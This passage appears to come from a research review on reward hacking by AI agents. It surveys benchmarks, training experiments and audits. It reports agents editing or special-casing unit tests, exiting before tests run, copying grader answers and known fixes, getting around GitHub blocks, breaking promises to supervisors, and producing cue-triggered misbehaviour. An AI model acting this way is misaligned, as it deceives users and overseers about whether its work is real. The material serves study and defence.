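The prompts also left out the purpose of each game. When Çağatan and Zhao told a third model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. *AI Safety Gridworlds* concedes that such puzzles can seem unfair, because agents cannot observe the measure used to evaluate them. A test of cheating is fairer if the designers tell the agent what they want.

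### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks with clear written specifications and altered the unit tests to contradict them. For example, the specification might require a function to return 2, while the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The instructions were to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent can pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and nobody has to judge the code. Agents could read and edit the test files and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure.

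Cheating rates depended heavily on the kind of task. When the researchers altered one expected value, GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of short contest problems but 76 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test or interfered with the comparison of outputs.

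*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) objects that many of these passes come from correcting a faulty test, which a user might welcome. The agents still broke an explicit instruction, but someone who wants a working program would probably mind that less than a program that only appears to work. The design also makes it impossible for any agent to pass honestly, so it measures what agents do when they are stuck and provides little evidence of how often they cheat when they could do the job properly.

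### Visible tests and hidden tests

Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard contest problems, nearly all of which had fair tests. The agent could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back up to ten per problem. They also checked for edits to the test files, used language models to judge the submitted code, and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

Clear reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with fair tests. The rate was 0.7 percent for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, 2.1 percent for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.7 percent for Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Code also submitted "heuristic solutions" to 20.7 percent of the problems, such as one that works out the answer for small inputs and always returns 0 for large ones. The researchers class these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate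 from about 2 percent to about 23 percent. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. Codex cheated on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

The hidden tests were an imperfect detector. Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacking, three as heuristic solutions, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. By contrast, three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests as well.

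This matters for interpreting *SpecBench*, which uses the difference between the two pass rates as its measure of reward hacking:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a correct program would pass both sets.

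Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the procedure for choosing which drafts to refine. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. On projects of more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. But project size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

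These gaps should worry a developer who relies on visible tests, whatever the cause. But they include honest failures to connect a program's parts as well as cheating, so they are not cheating rates.

### Shortcuts in longer jobs

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Like most real work, these tasks have an honest solution and some unplanned shortcuts. The system records every command and file access, and fixed rules flag behaviour such as reading the grader's files, changing the scoring code or inventing the output of a skipped step. A separate program checks whether the answer is right, so a run can be both correct and flagged. In one log search, o3 found the grader's precomputed answers and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of the roughly eight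 an honest search takes.

Thaman tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a cheating rate of 0 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for GPT-4o, 4.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11.8 percent for o3. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed cases among 50 unflagged runs. When Thaman linked the steps into chains, cheating rose sharply when the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer verify its own work.

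*BAITBENCH* reports a far higher rate, with its judges labelling 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Its tasks are small machine-learning problems in which the designers planted a shortcut, whereas Thaman says that the jobs in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* copy common practice and contain no deliberate weaknesses. *BAITBENCH* presents its figure as a lower bound on how often agents take score-raising shortcuts when these are available. The figure is not a lower bound for ordinary work, because most ordinary tasks are not built around a shortcut.

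Most of these tests involve code. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer, friendly or abusive, a link for rating the conversation. The agent's score is the share of abusive customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't. An agent that forgets the link equally often with everyone should therefore score about zero, though chance can push the average slightly higher because negative differences are counted as zero. In another setting, an agent can meet its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, it has to summarise an article from a file that turns out to be empty, and an invented summary will pass the automatic check.

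Every leading model in the tests cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of cheating, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Two of Thaman's 13 models, V3 and R1-Zero from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). Those intervals correspond to roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, each in about 275 scored cases, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

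The breakdown by kind of job is less convincing. Thaman reports an exploit rate for V3 of between 0.4 and 0.8 percent in each of the four kinds. But the paper describes ten instances of six steps for each kind, and a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7 percent. The overall contrast is large enough that this discrepancy doesn't undermine it.

The pair provides more limited evidence about reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had more of it than V3, but also lacked the worked examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Either difference could raise the cheating rate, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Cheating rates differ in the same direction between models at other companies, such as GPT-4o and o3, but those models also differ in many ways.

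Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which developers had trained the first model further to produce the second. The cheating rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The increase was 56 percent between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a more fully trained relative of R1-Zero. In Thaman's pair, the rates were 0.6 and 13.9 percent, which differ by a factor of about 23. The two studies use different tasks, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat Thaman's result as the typical effect of reinforcement learning.

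Cheating rose by an average of 301 percent across the pairs in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. This fits the developers' focus on mathematics and code in reinforcement learning. Some of the increase comes simply from the newer models being more capable, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Comparing one model with itself before and after training avoids many of these problems. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in their grid puzzles. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. This is good evidence that training on a flawed reward widens the gap between the proxy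 reward and the intended goal, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on a sound reward would make a model cheat.

### Asking an agent not to cheat

In 2025, METR tested whether a sentence in the prompt would stop o3 from cheating on a machine-learning engineering task. The researchers ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted the runs in which the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

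| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is only two runs and could easily be chance, as could the apparent rise to 95 percent. None of these requests came close to stopping the cheating on this task. The experiment doesn't measure o3's average rate of cheating, because METR chose a task on which the model often cheated. On HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks, an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of harder research tasks in which the model could read the entire scoring code.

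Other instructions have reduced cheating much more. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on contest problems with contradictory tests. All four forbade changing the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under the loosest prompt to 1 percent under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the strict prompt was already in use, they also gave agents a way to end the run and refer the problem to a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

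The difference probably arose because these prompts gave the agent something acceptable to do when it got stuck, whereas "do not cheat" only ruled out an option that the agent might not have classed as cheating. The results in *BAITBENCH* fit this explanation, since a prompt about the validity of the method reduced cheating there by only 6.2 percentage points.

Forbidding the exact exploit in the prompt can also help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for each setting, cheating fell almost to zero in the sales task but fell less in the coding tasks. They point out that people who deploy agents usually can't write such specific prompts because they won't know all the possible exploits.

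### When cheating distorts the score

METR uses its software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR did not publish the rate, but it showed how much the cheating affected the estimate:

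| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways of handling runs with cheating is clearly right. Counting such a run as a failure underestimates the agent's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

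Agents can also raise a score by looking up the answer. SWE-bench and its successors consist of problems that programmers have already solved, often in public. Rogero describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, in which a language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the newer SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix. This is a serious flaw in a benchmark, because the score no longer measures whether the model can work out a repair. Retrieval is weaker evidence of misbehaviour, since a programmer with a broken program would usually be glad if an assistant found an existing fix.

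A second audit found more elaborate behaviour at a much lower rate. According to Rogero, Anthropic examined runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In 18 runs the model tried to identify the test and recover the answer key, and it succeeded in two. How often a model cheats can vary widely with the task, however. Rogero also cites METR's finding that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a software test.

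Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a 1 percent rate of reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, on coding tasks prone to such behaviour. They add that Anthropic has not released the tasks or said much about its detector. In its card for GPT-5.6, quoted by Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", which confirms METR's observation but gives no frequency. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but such a model could still cheat on many coding tests. The benchmark rates above come from older models, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to models of late 2026.

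### Do abler models cheat more?

Researchers disagree about this, and their tests define cheating in different ways:

| Source | What counts as cheating | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | Abler models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Cursor's audit, cited by Rogero | Retrieving a known solution | Abler models generally cheat more, except OpenAI's GPT models |
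| *SpecBench* | Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones | Abler models have smaller gaps |
| Gabor and colleagues | Storing answers or tampering with tests | No significant trend over time, but a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |

Much of the disagreement could arise even if all models were equally inclined to cheat. Suppose two agents each try to cheat on half of the tasks they cannot solve honestly. If the weaker agent can solve 40 percent of the tasks and the stronger one 80 percent, the weaker agent tries to cheat on 30 percent of all tasks and the stronger one on 10 percent, so cheating appears to fall with ability. On impossible tasks, both agents try to cheat half the time. If only half of the weaker agent's attempts work but all of the stronger agent's do, and the test counts only successful cheating, the measured rate will be 25 percent for the weaker agent and 50 percent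 for the stronger one, so cheating appears to rise with ability.

There is evidence for both effects. Thaman made the same jobs harder without adding new shortcuts, roughly doubling the number of tool calls in a typical honest solution. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Gabor and colleagues warn that the fall in cheating they observed among Anthropic's models may only mean that the models now cheat on harder problems instead. They also saw Claude Code store some expected answers and still fail the visible tests, an attempt that *ImpossibleBench* would not count.

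Cheating rates also vary by model family. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of the work (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but their cheating rates were 0 and 11.8 percent, presumably because their developers trained them differently. How a family compares with others also depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the two models that cheated least in Nishimura-Gasparian's mostly non-coding settings, but it stood out for its high rate on Gabor's contest problems.

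*SpecBench* counts failures of competence along with cheating. More capable models have fewer such failures, so its gap would tend to shrink even if they cheated just as often. Zhong and colleagues found a different bias in language-model judges, which caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If developers give more capable agents longer tasks and keep the same judge, more of the cheating will go unnoticed.

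Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of ability by varying how much the same model reasoned before acting. All six models cheated more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. Extra reasoning seems to help an agent find an exploit in some tasks and an honest solution in others.

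### Making tests harder to exploit

Thaman also ran the jobs in a hardened environment, which kept the grader's files away from the agent, protected the scoring code, varied the intermediate results and checked each step. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the agents could evidently do most of the work without the shortcuts. Protecting the scoring process was the most effective single measure, followed by restricting access to files, but neither alone achieved half of the reduction.

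Zhong and colleagues tried simpler restrictions. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, partly because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. It also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

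A low cheating rate after hardening covers only the exploits that the designers know how to detect, so Thaman describes all the reported rates as lower bounds. He expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits. Some agents already look for ways around restrictions. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get past the block.

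## Training experiments and audits: how a rewarded habit spreads

Tests of finished models show how often they cheat, but rarely where the habit came from. Developers can trace the habit through their training records, and outside researchers can train models on a reward they know to be flawed. Both groups have found habits in situations where no reward had encouraged them.

### The goblin audit

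OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors shows how a developer can trace a habit, in this case a harmless one, back through the model's training. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

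The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and the investigators looked at which conversations mentioned goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with an instruction to use language playfully. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. If the models had merely picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

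The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. The investigators therefore used the training records to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

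This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that they remained much rarer without it but rose by nearly the same proportion. To take invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 100 to 300 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have tripled from 1 to 3 per thousand without it.

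### From reward to training data and back

OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. Playful answers earn a higher reward, and some of them happen to contain the word "goblin", so training makes both the playful style and the word more common. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. This makes the model use the word more often, and the new answers containing it can end up in the next batch of examples.

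A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigation had started with two words, but it also uncovered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

The loop also explains why GPT-5.5 kept the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because the habit was by then in the weights and retiring the personality had only removed a prompt. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppresses mentions of goblins, and it published a command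 for users who want to restore them.

Experimental evidence supports the part of the loop that runs through training data. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which researchers let models learn to cheat in four small games, then fine-tuned "student" models on the output of one that had become practised at it. This made the student models cheat more.

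A benchmark could have measured how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins. Connecting those mentions with a reward for a personality that GPT-5.5 didn't have required records of how competing answers had scored and of what went into the fine-tuning data.

Even so, the account of how the habit spread rests on correlation. OpenAI does not report training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. Something else, such as goblins already present in shared training data, could have raised mentions at the same pace with and without the prompt. The search of the fine-tuning data found material that could have fed the loop, but it doesn't show how much of the rise that material caused. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" transfer, which seems right. The repair won't fully settle the matter, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so either change could be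 responsible if the goblin mentions disappear.

A similarly structured controlled experiment produced much less spread. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. Seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. They also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for those rewritten as a story or left in plain words. One likely reason is that the training penalised harmful answers to the plain requests. OpenAI's reward applied only under one prompt, so it did not discourage the habit elsewhere.

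### Training with and without a block on cheating

Coding agents learn to cheat more directly in training, because the training environment sometimes contains the answer. The Qwen team, which trains open models, had agents repair real projects from GitHub. A project's version history may include the fix the agent is supposed to write. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team removed the obvious routes to later versions, but as training went on the agents found others, by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy. Cutting off the network would have stopped this, but agents also need it for legitimate tasks, such as installing software.

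To stop this, the team blocked any command that combined a repository link with a tool for fetching from the network, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, during training with and without the block. With the block, the score improved and the average run lengthened from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. Without it, the agent learned to use more and more commands to retrieve the known fix as it became more capable.

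This is closer to an experiment than the goblin audit was, because the team changed the environment and observed what happened. But the curves show scores, which count both real and copied repairs in the run without the block. The evidence that cheating stopped comes from the team, who inspected trajectories manually and found it "effectively eliminated". The report gives no cheating rate for either run.

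These attempts can be counted, though imperfectly. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked them during a training run by searching trajectories for phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's whole history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models also copied finished code from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source code, which a search for history commands would miss.

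### From cheating to sabotage

A coding agent that learns to copy fixes would be a more serious problem if learning to cheat also made it dishonest or destructive in other work. This idea comes from research in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nature Asia reports that the model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) includes praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice among its examples.

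Betley's team chose the bad examples deliberately. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether reinforcement learning could have the same effect when a model discovered that cheating was rewarded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. MacDiarmid's team first told a model about some ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making the program exit before the tests can run. They did this either in the model's prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, invented articles and blog posts that describe the cheats as ordinary facts. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training on which those cheats worked.

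The training rewarded only the coding, but *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models which learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

Anthropic then gave the cheating models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A model that had misbehaved in 10 of 100 such runs might still misbehave in 7, while passing every chat-like test.

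Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models, with 7 billion parameters, averaged a misalignment rate of 12.8 percent over six tests, but about 85 percent of that came from a single test, in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so in 65 percent of runs. For the largest model, misalignment hardly rose in one version of the experiment and fell in another.

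Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and repeated the training five times. As a control, they trained the model on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. The control makes this good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause wider misbehaviour. Together with the British results, it also suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training, so Anthropic's result is a poor guide to how misaligned another model would become.

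### Pleasing the grader

A model that has learned to cheat may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned a more general tendency to do whatever scores well. The general tendency is more worrying, because a model that had it would behave well only where it predicted that good behaviour would score well. It is hard to test for, because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) rewards what the user wants.

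Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model has learned about the grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader favours some behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

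gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it.

A model that ignores the grader and follows the other party should have a negative gap. The two parties' wishes must conflict because, when the researchers tried documents about one party at a time, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The test then couldn't show whose wishes the models were following.

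In the most striking test, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The researchers tested an early and a late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
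|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more inclined to follow the grader during training. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the model's tendency to favour one side over the other changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions had only become better at learning from documents of any kind.

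Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so those cheats alone are a poor explanation for the increase. But comparing the models before and after training can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of extra reinforcement learning on code.

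The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the product OpenAI released. The method also relies on fine-tuning, which may change more than the intended belief. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both made honesty more prominent. Comparing two matched copies removes much of this side effect. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the grader's influence grew in this run, but weaker evidence of how often the finished model would break a promise in ordinary use.

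### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, trains the model, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The idea is the same as in an open-book exam, where a pupil who looks up the answers isn't breaking any rule and so gets no practice in breaking rules. Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

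MacDiarmid and colleagues think that telling a model it may cheat works by interrupting the association between cheating and bad character. Much of the text a model is trained on portrays cheats as bad characters, so a model rewarded for cheating may take on their other traits too. If the prompt permits cheating, cheating no longer implies anything about character.

The technique can reduce the spread of cheating to other behaviour, though it does not stop a model from cheating on the training tasks and may speed it up. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75 to 90 percent reduction in misalignment in Anthropic's experiment, and add that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. In Jose and Stastny's runs, one of the prompts included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about the same for misalignment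 as models that had never learned to cheat.

The British team found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. It trained one model under six different prompts, and the highest rates of unwanted behaviour on two of the tests came with inoculation prompts. In reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which draw out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to inoculate better, so developers can compare candidate prompts before training. Anthropic warns in its account of the work that this relationship is noisy, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

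Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be inoculated once, before any training that might reward cheating, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were worse, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without any inoculation. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. A model's statements about cheating therefore seem to be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

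Teaching good conduct in advance didn't prevent cheating either. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, including a rule never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. It still learned to cheat on coding problems with impossible tests, although it cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks. In their experiment with harmful requests, the constitution slowed the rise in harmful answers but left the final rate about the same. In 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model trained on the constitution first argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the model without a constitution.

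### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A model may pass the usual tests after such a remedy only because the tests lack the cue that triggers its misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when asked about boredom on a road trip.

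Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation had the same result. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under standard questioning. When told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding examples, it gave them 22.3 percent of the time. Training on good examples afterwards was more effective. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the coding cue fell to 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without the cue.

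Inoculation prompting can create a new trigger for the behaviour it is meant to suppress. One experiment used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format. Asked for its name in that format, a model trained on this data without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. Most inoculated models almost never did, but restoring the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Some also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

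A possible explanation is that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the general look of the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also produced internal states closer to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. Similarity between these states was a better predictor of how much of the behaviour returned than similarity between the prompts' texts.

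These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers written by other models, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers and usually its own reasoning. Both differences seem to reduce misalignment. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training that included written reasoning reduced it from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The problem may therefore be milder in Anthropic's production training than in the Hitler experiment, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

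Hidden cues are hard to find from outside. A tester who has never heard of the poisoned recipes has no particular reason to ask about fishing trips, and there are too many possible cues to try them all. A developer can search the training data for doubtful examples and write similar test prompts, but this works only if someone recognises the examples as doubtful.

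## Agents that keep adapting after release

The training experiments produced habits that were in the weights before anyone used the models. Some agents also keep changing after release, because their developers retrain them on data from live use or because their context or stored memory changes.

### Retraining Composer on its users

Cursor's coding model, Composer, works inside a code editor that records how people respond to it. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark of software tasks, and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from the current model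 or one very close to it. Older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Each version influences the reactions that train the next, which makes the loop performative in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues' theory.

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which compare results between groups of users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these modest gains.

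The rate of kept edits can also rise because an agent stops attempting hard requests. Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests are hard, and that users keep 90 percent of the edits on easy requests but only 40 percent on hard ones. If the agent always makes an edit, users keep 80 percent of its edits. If it skips the hard requests, they keep 90 percent, but the agent does less of their work. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but the company did catch Composer drifting towards this behaviour.

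### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, calls tools to read files or run commands, but some of its calls are invalid and cannot run. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, which would be reasonable if such calls were accidental. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples.

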